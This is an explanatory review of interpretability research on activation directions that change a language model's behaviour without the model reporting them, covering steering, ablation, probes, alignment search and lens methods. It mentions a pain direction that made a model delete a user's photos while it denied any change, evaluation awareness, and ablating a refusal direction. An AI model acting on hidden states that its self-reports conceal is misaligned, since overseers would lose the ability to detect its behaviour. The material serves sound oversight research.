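# Activation subspaces that steer a language model's behaviour but that the model cannot report

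## What it means to steer behaviour without being reportable

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that carry information about the text, such as its language, the length of the current line or the coming rhyme. Researchers can decode some of this information, change it mid-run to see what happens to the output, or ask the model about it. Sometimes changing the activations alters the model's behaviour, but its answer stays the same when someone asks about the information that was changed.

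Blindsight is a roughly similar condition in humans. People with blindsight can guess the location of an object in a damaged part of their visual field better than chance, while reporting that they saw nothing there. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compare this to language models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their paper contains the largest body of direct evidence on the subject. It comes from Anthropic and concerns the company's own models, mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. There is less independent work, and it uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

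*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that a model's self-reports are the most readily available evidence about its internal states, and that safety oversight and assessments of AI welfare increasingly rely on them. If a state can make a model more likely to delete a user's files while the model still reports that nothing has changed, its self-report is a poor check on that state.

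### Activations, directions and subspaces

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear projection, computes something, and adds the result back. That result stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. The vector has a few hundred numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the value of this vector at one layer and one position.

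After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks its next token from those scores.

A direction is a line through the space of possible activations. If *v* is a vector of length one along that line, the inner product *v*·*h* gives the amount of the activation *h* that lies along *v*. It is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A linear subspace is everything one can reach by adding multiples of a few directions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews work suggesting that many concepts correspond to directions. Researchers have used such directions to decode internal states and to control behaviour.

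The two main operations are steering and ablation. Steering adds a multiple of a direction *v* to the activation *h* while the model runs, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. Ablation removes the component of *h* along *v*, replacing *h* with *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a well-known 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that ablating a single direction makes chat models refuse harmful instructions less often while preserving their general capabilities.

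The architecture allows a subspace to influence a model's behaviour without the model being able to report it. Attention heads, which move information between token positions, each work on small subspaces of the residual stream, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that two heads can therefore write to entirely separate subspaces and never interact. So the computation behind a behaviour need not draw on the same subspace as the computation behind the model's answer about that behaviour.

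### The two-part test

The claim that a subspace steers behaviour without being reportable has two parts, and each needs its own experiment.

1. **Influence.** Changing the activation inside the subspace changes some named behaviour, by more than a comparably disruptive random change does.
2. **Silence.** The same change does not alter the model's answer when someone asks about the content that the subspace carries.

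"The same change" means a change at the same layer and token positions, with the same strength. Otherwise the behavioural experiment might use a stronger change than the report experiment, and that difference could explain why only the behaviour changed. The question must also be about what the representation encodes. If it encodes fear, an unchanged answer about the weather doesn't show that the model can't report it.

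A steered model writes altered text, and it can then infer from its own words that something is off, as any outside reader could. Ferrara controls for this by showing the model the same altered transcript with the steering switched off and counting only what the steered report adds. In his main runs on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, a model named an injected pain state in only one condition. It did so in 4 of 120 trials with steering on, and in 3 of the same 120 when given the text alone.

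Showing that a model cannot report a subspace's content is also harder than showing that the subspace influences its behaviour, because a differently worded question might have drawn the content out. Reportability comes in degrees, too. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the Gurnee paper, describes representations outside the privileged set as "less reportable", which is more careful than "unreportable". The test also assumes that a model's answers can be separated from the rest of its behaviour, although answering is itself something the model does.

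Steering along many directions does make a model mention what they represent. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers steered models along directions fitted to detect whether a model represents its situation as a test. Over 1,000 prompts, steering at the right layer and strength made the models mention being tested more often, though the size of the increase varied between models. A model's failure to mention what a direction represents is therefore a finding about that direction, not an automatic result of steering.

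### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose the residual stream activation *h* holds three numbers instead of thousands. The report depends on *h* through *r* = (1, 0, 0), so the report score *r*·*h* is the first number. The behaviour depends on *h* through *b* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the behaviour score *b*·*h* is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second.

At *h* = (1, 0, 0), the report score is 1 and the behaviour score is 0.6. Steering by 2 units along *v* = (0, 1, 0) gives (1, 2, 0). This raises the behaviour score by 1.6, to 2.2, and leaves the report score at 1, so the push passes both parts of the test.

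*r* and *b* overlap in the first coordinate, so a push along it would move both behaviour and report. A silent direction still exists because *b* has a part that *r* lacks. Subtracting from *b* its component along *r* leaves (0, 0.8, 0), which points along *v*. A direction can therefore influence behaviour without affecting report even when *r* and *b* overlap, as long as the overlap is imperfect.

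A later layer could copy *v* into *r* by adding the activation's amount along *v* to its amount along *r*. The steered activation (1, 2, 0) then becomes (3, 2, 0), while the unsteered activation (1, 0, 0) doesn't change because it has nothing along *v*. Steering now raises the report score from 1 to 3, so the content has become reportable. The behaviour score rises by 2.8 if the behaviour depends on the activation after the copy, or by 1.6, as in the simpler case, if it depends on the activation before the copy.

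The last step changed only the computation between *v* and *r*, so whether a direction is reportable depends on everything downstream of it. In terms of the activations at the point of steering, the report now depends on the sum of the first two numbers. This sum corresponds to the direction (1, 1, 0), so *v* is no longer perpendicular to the direction that determines the report. To find which directions affect what the model says, researchers have to trace the output back through the later layers in this way. The Jacobian lens of Gurnee and colleagues does this on average over many contexts.

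One can also block the copy by holding the first coordinate at 1, its value in the undisturbed run. The report score then returns to 1, while the behaviour score still rises by 1.6. Researchers call this clamping, and it separates a direction's own effect from its effect through the reportable direction.

In a real model, whether a representation can be put into words can depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages with lines of a fixed width. When the task was only to continue the text, the model broke its lines in about the right place, but they found no trace of a character count with their lens. When they asked for the count, number words appeared in the lens and the model answered correctly.

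The example leaves out at least one important step. Real models rescale the activation to a standard length before the unembedding. Rescaling (1, 2, 0) to length one reduces its first coordinate to about 0.45, compared with 1 for the unsteered vector. The push along *v* therefore weakens the report without adding any content to it. Strong steering can blur an answer about any topic in this way, which is one reason to compare it with random pushes of similar effect.

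### The four combinations

Influence and reportability can each be present or absent, and the three-dimensional model, without the copying layer, contains all four cases.

| Adding 2 units along | Change in behaviour score | Change in report score | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | +1.2 | +2 | influential and reportable |
| (0, 1, 0) | +1.6 | 0 | influential, not reportable |
| (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | +1.6 | reportable, not influential |
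| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | neither |

A direction that represents the language of a passage can be both influential and reportable. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a Spanish text and exchanged the activation's components along the "Spanish" and "French" directions, leaving the rest unchanged. They call this operation a swap. When asked which language the passage was in, the model then answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez.

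The same swap is also a case of report without influence. Swapping the directions changed the model's answer, but when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in fluent Spanish. A direction's place in the table therefore depends on which behaviour is being considered, and a claim about its influence is incomplete unless it specifies that behaviour.

Ferrara provides the clearest independent example of a direction that influences a model's behaviour but that the model does not report. He used a "pain direction" that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found in open-weight models, which separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and the like. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, had to choose between a button that deletes the user's photographs and one that turns on a desk lamp. Without steering, it never deleted the photographs. It deleted them in 80%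 of trials under the pain direction, compared with 29% under a sadness direction and 22.5% under a random one. When Ferrara added the pain direction during neutral tasks and then asked whether anything had changed, the model never named pain.

That result deserves some caution because the random direction also had an effect, and in a related version of the task the choices depended heavily on which button the prompt described first. Ferrara also trained a small add-on to the model that correctly names the state on every task held back from training. "Not reportable" in this example therefore applies only to the model without the add-on and to the questions he asked it.

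Anyone who decodes activations always risks finding directions that neither influence the model's behaviour nor can be reported by it. *Representation Without Control* (2026), a study of whether language models show a known human bias in risk-taking, warns that a variable can be linearly readable and still be "epiphenomenal", meaning that it is present in the activations but has no causal effect on the output. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example. They disturbed the activations of one sentence out of nine and trained a classifier to find which one. In a 32-billion-parameter network with random weights, the classifier was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Because the network was untrained, it had no skills that could use this information and no language to report it in.

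Two kinds of result resemble a pass on the two-part test but fall short of it. In the first, a model fails to report decodable information, but nobody has checked whether that information influences its behaviour. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, Rubin and colleagues' classifier located the disturbed sentence 98.3% of the time while the model's own answer stayed at chance. The experiment did not test whether the information changed any behaviour besides the answer. In the second, a behaviour continues after researchers change its reportable counterpart, as with the Spanish continuation. This indicates that the behaviour depends on something else, but does not identify what that is or show that the model would fail to report a change to it.

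### Three meanings of "readout"

Papers in this area use "readout" in at least three senses, and an argument can switch between them without anyone noticing.

The unembedding converts the model's final activation into scores for the next token. It does this at every position, whether or not anyone has asked a question. Researchers can also read activations with a probe, which is a classifier they train on activations, or with a lens, which translates an activation into a ranked list of words. Reportability concerns a third kind of readout, the model's answer in words to a question about what it represents or notices.

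Gurnee and colleagues give an example where the unembedding and the lens give different results. They told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a crookedly hung painting. Midway through the word "crookedly", their lens showed "orange" across a range of layers, while the model's output was just the rest of the word.

Researchers often use the unembedding or a lens in place of the model's written answer because either takes a single pass through the model and leaves no free text to interpret. Rubin and colleagues, for instance, compared the scores for the digits 1 to 9 at the end of the prompt and took the highest-scoring digit as the model's answer, without having it write a reply. A lens can also be a good substitute. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens output just before the model answered "Soccer",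 and swapping in "Rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby".

A probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model cannot report. In his earlier *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Ferrara asked eight open-weight models whether their own computation had been altered. None did better than chance, although their activations contained the information. His pain experiments found this gap even at the end of the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, a probe on the last layer identified which of seven conditions was in force with 99.5% accuracy. Yet the pain direction changed the log-probability of the option "pain" by only −0.01, while a direction for joy raised that of its own option by 1.06 and one for the ocean by 2.22.

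A failed answer can also mislead, because the same model may succeed when the disturbance is at a different layer. Rubin and colleagues found that the fully trained base model picked out the disturbed sentence 89.6% of the time when they made the disturbance at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time at layer 6, with the same question and relative strength.

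## How probing, steering and ablation identify a subspace, and how each can mislead

Researchers can find a candidate subspace in two ways. They can compare activations from texts that differ in some property and keep the direction that separates the two groups, but editing activations along that direction may not affect the output. Or they can adjust a direction through training until an edit along it changes the output as intended. The trained direction may work through a part of the network the model doesn't normally use. It could then easily be mistaken for a direction whose content the model can't report, because in ordinary use it has no content to report.

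### Fitting a direction to activations

The simplest candidate is a difference of means. A researcher runs the model on texts with the property and on matched texts without it, records the activation at one layer and position, averages each group, and subtracts the second mean from the first: *v* = μ₊ − μ₋.

Researchers can also train a probe on the same activations. The probe usually estimates the probability that the text has the property as σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where *h* is the activation vector and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the weights *w* and the offset *b*. The weights also define a direction, so researchers can steer along *w*.

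The two methods can give different directions for the same property. Suppose an activation holds two numbers, (*y* + *n*, *n*), where *y* is 1 with the property and −1 without it, and *n* is unrelated variation that averages zero. The difference of means is (2, 0). A probe detects the property better with *w* = (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first cancels *n* and leaves *y*. But (1, −1) is a worse steering vector, because adding it lowers the second number as much as it raises the first, and the second number doesn't depend on the property.

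A probe will also use any difference between the two sets of texts, including their wording. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained probes for six properties, including how much effort the prompt asks for and the kind of reader the answer is for. The prompts in each pair contained the same question and differed only in framing. In a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the effort probe reached 100% accuracy at the output of the first layer. At that depth, it may simply be detecting the words of the instruction.

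### Steering at several strengths and layers

A steering sweep tests whether the candidate affects the model's behaviour. The researcher rescales *v* to a unit vector *v̂* and adds α*v̂* to the activation at several layers, using a range of strengths α. A small α may change nothing, and a large one makes the text incoherent.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tried 14 steering strengths between 0.4 and 100 at layers spread across each of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had a language model grade every continuation for the concept and for fluency, and took the harmonic mean, which is low if either grade is low. They chose the best strength on one set of opening phrases and scored it on another. Using the same phrases for both would have inflated the score of any direction, even a useless one, because the score would be the best of 14.

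*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews evidence that a vector which works on average can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual prompts. Braun tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of questions about assistant behaviour and personality. Vectors were more reliable when the differences between paired training activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations separated well along the vector. He also found that differently worded training prompts gave clearly different vectors for the same behaviour, and that these worked about equally well. A model that fails to report one of these vectors may therefore still be able to report the others.

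Braun suspects that a straight line is often a poor approximation to how the model represents a behaviour. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a loop. When they moved the activation around the loop, the model's answer passed through the days in order, but when they moved it in a straight line across the middle, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Near the midpoint of that line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. An odd change in behaviour under steering may therefore come from activations the model never produces on its own.

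### Directions that researchers can decode but not steer with

People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open than after a settled one, which economists call the realization effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett looked for this effect in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They computed a difference-of-means direction at layer 18 from 756 pairs of prompts, and it also separated open from settled outcomes on new prompts. They then used the direction to steer the model on 648 prompts that asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs.

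Steering raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs at strengths from +50 to +150, but also by about 12 francs at −50. The median change was zero at every strength. If the direction controlled wagers, positive and negative steering should have had opposite effects.

Before steering, the direction had looked relevant because prompts that scored one standard deviation higher along it drew wagers 84 francs larger. When Walsh and Barkett controlled for the prompts' subject, amounts and source, the difference fell to 5 francs, which was not statistically significant.

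A null result like this is informative only if there is evidence that the intervention could have had an effect. As a check, the researchers had the model label each scenario as realized or paper (still open). Steering at +100 raised the share of "realized" labels from 14% to 20%, and −100 lowered it to 12%, so the direction barely changed even the judgement it should influence most directly. Some prompts in this check also contained the instruction twice, and in the wager experiment about a quarter of the prompts at each strength were dropped because they lacked valid answers. The direction may well be inert, but a badly chosen layer or token position would give much the same results.

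The model was also poor at reporting the distinction, labelling only about 17% of the settled scenarios correctly across the three strengths. The variable can therefore reasonably be placed in the "neither" row of the table of combinations.

Li and colleagues found a wider gap between decoding and steering for audience expertise, meaning whether the prompt asks for an explanation suited to a researcher or a small child. Their probes decoded it with 99% accuracy in the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 100% in the 235-billion-parameter one. But switching from negative to positive steering changed their behavioural score by less than 0.05, while the same procedure for effort changed the score by 0.44 in the smaller model and 1.13 in the larger. Li and colleagues call states like audience expertise "read-only".

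The experiment doesn't fully support that label. Li and colleagues tested only the strengths −1, 0 and +1. They also fitted the audience probe on general-knowledge questions but steered the model on school mathematics problems, where the intended reader probably matters less. Their success in steering effort shows that a strength of 1 is enough for some directions, but not that it is enough for the audience direction.

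### Which directions have large effects downstream

Shafran and Geva explain why directions differ so much. Let *J* be the matrix that gives the change in every token's output score for a small change in the activation, so that a small push *v* changes the scores by *Jv*. Let *r* be a list with a 1 for every token associated with the concept and a 0 for every other token. The change in the total probability of the concept's tokens is then approximately

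σ(*Jv*) × σ(*r*) × Corr(*r*, *Jv*),

where σ now stands for a standard deviation over the vocabulary, and the model's current probabilities weight both the standard deviations and the correlation.

The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the output. The second, responsiveness, depends on how likely the concept's tokens already are. If their total probability is *q*, responsiveness equals √(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is 0.5 when *q* is 50% but only about 0.1 when *q* is 1%. The third, alignment, is high when the push raises the scores of the concept's tokens relative to those of other tokens. In the experiments, low capacity cut the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness cut it by 95%. With low alignment, steering could suppress the concept it was meant to promote.

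To find the directions with high capacity, Shafran and Geva compute the matrix *G* = *J*ᵀ*FJ*, where *F* = diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ converts changes in the scores into changes in the probabilities *p*. The output is most sensitive to the eigenvectors of *G* with the largest eigenvalues. The median effective number of these directions was between 23 and 47 depending on the model, or only about 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream. The directions changed with the context.

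They then trained "causal probes", which are ordinary probes confined to a high-capacity subspace. After each training step, they projected the weights back onto the top eigenvectors of *G* averaged over the training texts. With 128 eigenvectors, the median steering score was higher than that of ordinary probes by 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what a probe learns therefore helps with detection but is nearly useless for control. However, the gain mostly brings probes up to the level of the difference of means, which often steered about as well as a causal probe.

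The three factors concern only the probability of words associated with a concept. A direction that changed a decision without changing the vocabulary around it would therefore have high capacity and low alignment. It would look like a failure, even though that combination is the interesting one for anyone searching for silent directions.

### Random directions and learned subspaces

We can learn little from a steering result unless we know what an arbitrary push of the same size would do. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested models on texts in which an object has one colour in reality and another in, for example, a painting. Steering Qwen2.5-3B along a difference of means flipped its answer to the painting's colour 48% of the time, and the rate was similar across repeated runs.

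They then did the same with 20 random directions of equal length, choosing the best strength for each just as they had for the steering vector. The random flip rates ranged from 0.16 to 0.58, with a mean of 0.40, so the steering vector's rate of 0.48 was well within the random range. Comparing it with only one random direction could have hidden this. In three single draws at one layer, the random flip rate varied from 0.02 to 0.57, and 0.48 would have looked like a real effect if the only comparison were the draw that gave 0.02.

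Distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns a subspace from the effects of editing it. The researcher takes two inputs, a target and a source, and copies part of the source's activation into the run on the target:

*ĥ* = *h*_target + *RR*ᵀ(*h*_source − *h*_target).

The columns of *R* are *k* perpendicular unit vectors, where *k* is the dimension of the subspace. Training adjusts *R*, but not the model's own parameters, to minimise the average of −log *p*(*c* | *x*, *ĥ*) over examples. Here *x* is the target input, and *c* is the answer the model should give if the chosen variable alone had taken the source's value. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new pairs on which the edited model gives that answer. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes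 a later version that also learns how many dimensions to use.

On new examples, Steele and colleagues obtained a flip rate of 0.883 with one learned direction, 0.967 with two and 1.000 with four. Copying along either a random direction or the difference of means gave 0.583, which is therefore the baseline. Two other models, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, reached 1.00 with one learned direction. Steele and colleagues also found that a subspace trained on one kind of context, such as hypotheticals, controlled others, such as beliefs and past events, far better than a random subspace did. This would be unlikely if the subspace had merely fitted its training examples.

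Even perfect control doesn't establish what a subspace represents. The paper that introduced the method reported perfect alignments for two relations, equality and lexical entailment (whether one word's meaning implies another's). On closer study, the entailment representation turned out to be made up of representations of the individual words.

### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised the more basic worry that training a subspace on its effects can create a variable instead of finding one the model already uses. Their toy network takes a number *x*, stores it as (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so its output equals *x*. The first entry is disconnected, because it never affects the output. The second is dormant, because it would affect the output if it changed but is always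 zero. Only the third passes *x* to the output.

Copying from a run on 5 into a run on 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the third entry unchanged. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of that difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding it to (1, 0, 1) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as though its input were 5, although the edit didn't change the entry that carries the input to the output. This happens because the disconnected first entry differs between the runs, so copying along this direction also changes the dormant second entry, which affects the output.

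Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 Small. They used a task in which Mary and John go to a store, John gives something to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". The model relies on the order in which the two names first appear, and editing that information should make it answer "John". They learned one direction for name order in the residual stream and another inside an MLP layer, the part of a transformer block that processes each position separately. Earlier work had found that this MLP layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Its 3,072 internal numbers pass through a matrix that discards at least 2,304 dimensions, so many directions inside the layer are disconnected from its output.

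| What Makelov and colleagues copied | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Learned MLP direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The disconnected part can't reach the output, so removing it from a genuine direction should make little difference, but here removing it eliminated most of the effect.

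Wu, Geiger and colleagues object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this test also rejects sound directions. In the toy network, the sound direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that copying from 5 into 1 with only the remainder gives 1.8, so the test would classify the sound direction as an illusion.

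That figure assumes the piece keeps its length of about 0.45. If it is rescaled to length one, it gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to widen the gap, but here it narrows it. Rescaling doesn't fix the test either, because the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling. In a network with a single output, the effective part of every direction points the same way, so this toy example can't show whether the test works.

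Wu and colleagues' complaints about the real experiments are stronger. In the name experiment, the direction Makelov and colleagues found in the MLP layer flipped only 4.2% of answers, which is arguably no finding at all. The defence is that several components of GPT-2 contribute to the answer, so one that reliably removes nearly half the preference still matters. Wu and colleagues got almost the same accuracies when they repeated the experiment, about 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, which almost guarantees success. The dispute is mainly over what to call an effect that appears only under intervention, which Wu and colleagues regard as an ordinary fact about the network's geometry.

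Editing the subspace can change the model's behaviour through a dormant pathway. Whatever we call this effect, it gives no reason to think that the subspace silently steers the model when nobody edits it.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common kinds of intervention, including distributed alignment search, and found that all of them produced activations unlike the model's natural ones (*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*). They call such a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later computation and "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways. Adding a training penalty for divergence kept the activations closer to natural ones at the same accuracy.

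Makelov and colleagues suggested that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion, since everything passes through it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) relies on that advice, and on choosing subspaces for their statistical independence instead of their effects. But *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that editing even the residual-stream direction in the GPT-2 study has a larger effect than copying the whole residual stream, which suggests that the edit adds something the natural state does not.

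### Ablation and compensation

Ablation tests what the model loses without a subspace. If the columns of *V* are perpendicular unit vectors, projection ablation replaces *h* with *h* − *VV*ᵀ*h*. This sets the chosen components to zero, which may be an unnatural value for them. If a component normally lies between 9 and 11, zeroing it shifts it by about ten units, when its normal range is only two units wide. Replacing *h* with *h* − *VV*ᵀ(*h* − μ), where μ is the average activation, sets each chosen component to its average and removes only the variation.

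A drop in performance after ablation can come from general damage. If performance doesn't drop, the model may still normally use the ablated subspace, because the rest of the network can compensate. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues, which found components in large language models that are normally dormant but become active when researchers ablate another component. The same information may also exist elsewhere in the network, where the ablation did not remove it.

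Ablation can miss a direction that drives a behaviour if a backup compensates for its removal. Suppose the behaviour score is *a* + max(0, 1 − *a*), where *a* is the component along the direction and the second term is the backup. Normally *a* is 1, the backup contributes 0 and the score is 1. Ablation sets *a* to 0, but the backup rises to 1, so the score is still 1. Steering *a* up to 3 raises the score to 3. If the backup were held at its normal value of 0 during ablation, the score would fall to 0.

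Compensation is a particular problem for claims about reportability. If a backup mechanism restores the model's answer after ablation, a direction that normally contributes to the model's report will appear to have no effect on it. An unchanged report under ablation is therefore weaker evidence that the model cannot report a direction than an unchanged report under steering.

### What a convincing study has to control

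Researchers should compare the candidate direction with dozens of random directions of the same length, using the same search for the best layer and strength. Even this comparison is lenient, because a random push of equal length disturbs the output less. Shafran and Geva found that difference-of-means directions had about 90% more capacity than random ones of the same length. A stricter comparison also includes random pushes strong enough to change the output probabilities by the same total amount as the candidate. Any effect the candidate has beyond those of the random pushes is more plausibly due to its content.

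Steering strength can be measured against how much *v̂*·*h* varies over ordinary text. Grant and colleagues mention published experiments that multiplied feature values by up to 15, which seems likely to produce abnormal activations. Smaller edits can also mislead. In distributed alignment search, the edit is never longer than the difference between two natural activations, but *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that it can still activate a dormant pathway. Copying the whole activation at the same place is a useful extra check, because it puts the model in a state that it reaches naturally.

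The test prompts should be new, and preferably from a different source. *Representation Without Control* used 40 further pairs written by a different model, DeepSeek. The direction still separated them, though less clearly on the prompts that asked for a wager. Testing only on prompts from the original sources could have led the researchers to mistake a feature of those sources for the property.

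Finally, a study has to measure behaviour and report under the same edit, and include unedited trials, because models sometimes report a change when there was none. Steele and colleagues come close to this design. They had Qwen2.5-3B state an object's colour or apply a rule that assigns colours to people, trained one subspace on each task, and measured both tasks under both edits. Editing the colour subspace flipped every stated colour and none of the assignments. Editing the rule subspace flipped every assignment and 32% of the stated colours, so the rule subspace is partly reportable, which a study that measured only the assignments would have missed. However, the "report" here is a statement about the text, which is easier to give than an account of the model's own state.

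## Which directions the output can express

We can't tell from the unembedding alone which directions a language model's output can express. The unembedding is the matrix that turns the model's final activation into token scores, so every word the model writes depends on it. Some directions hardly change any token's score, which makes them the obvious candidates for directions the model can't report, but they can still affect the output by other routes.

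### Weak directions of the unembedding

The unembedding matrix *W* has one row per token, and *Wh* is the list of token scores for the final activation *h*. A singular value decomposition of *W* gives perpendicular unit directions *v*ᵢ, each with a singular value σᵢ. Moving *h* by one unit along *v*ᵢ changes the list of scores by a vector of length σᵢ, so if σᵢ is close to zero, the move barely affects any token's score. Even a direction with a large singular value leaves the model's probabilities unchanged if it raises every score by the same amount, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

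In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) called the information in the weakest directions "dark signals". Many attention heads put most of their attention on the first token of a text when they have no useful information to move, and Cancedda traced this pattern in Llama 2 models to the weak directions. Suppressing large parts of the spectrum did little harm as long as the pattern remained.

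*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons that have unusually large output weights but write mostly into directions that hardly change the token scores directly. These neurons lengthen the activation, so the final normalization shrinks everything else in it.

In the three-dimensional example, rescaling cut the report score from 1 to about 0.45 in the same way. If that score belonged to one token and the only other token always scored 0, the first token's probability would fall from 73% to 61%, so it would still be the more likely token.

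After the last layer, a direction with no effect on the scores can only change the model's confidence. Earlier in the network it can do much more, because later layers can copy its content into directions with large singular values.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding directly to an intermediate activation, which gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies it to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers tested yield fillers such as "been", "not" and "a", while "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

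The logit lens assumes that every layer represents information in the same coordinates as the final layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that logit lens readings favour certain tokens, are unreliable in early layers, and fail entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

The tuned lens is meant to fix this by training a linear map and a constant for each layer so that their output matches the model's final prediction. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate steps. On a prompt where the model has to identify Mars before it can answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network. In early layers, almost all of its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant, which is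 the same for every input.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes its map from the model's own computation instead. A small change to the activation at layer ℓ and position *t* alters the final activation at that position and at every later one. For small changes the effect is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The lens uses the average of this matrix,

*J*_ℓ = E[∂*h*_final,*t′* / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*],

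over source positions *t*, over positions *t′* that are the same or later, and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The lens reading for an activation *h* is softmax(*W* norm(*J*_ℓ*h*)), where softmax turns scores into probabilities. Putting the identity matrix in place of *J*_ℓ gives back the logit lens.

Each row of *WJ*_ℓ is the J-lens vector of one token. It points in the direction in which a push of a given size at layer ℓ raises that token's score most on average. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the layer that adds the second number to the first has a Jacobian with rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Tracing the report direction (1, 0, 0) back through this layer gives (1, 1, 0), the direction in the layer's input that determines the report.

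*J-Space* reports that on the spider prompt, the J-lens shows "spiders" from layer 21, several layers before the logit lens does. The word ranks first in layers 22 to 24, and at layer 25 the reading changes to "legs" and "claws".

### What averaging over contexts keeps and discards

A Jacobian computed on a single text mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how the model uses the information in that text. Suppose a push along direction *a* raises the score of "France" by 1 in every context. A push along *b* raises it by 3 when a country is about to be named, and lowers it by 3 when France has just been ruled out. Averaged over equal numbers of both contexts, *a* has an effect of 1 and *b* has an effect of 0. The lens therefore keeps *a*, which makes the model more disposed to say "France" in general, and drops *b*, whose effect depends on the context.

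However, *b* has the larger effect on the word in each context. A direction missing from the lens may still influence the model's output, as long as it doesn't consistently push the output the same way across texts.

A lens reading can differ widely from the text. In one example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted to five, but the J-lens also showed "thoughts", "consciousness", "halfway" and "done". The last two words were in neither the prompt nor the reply.

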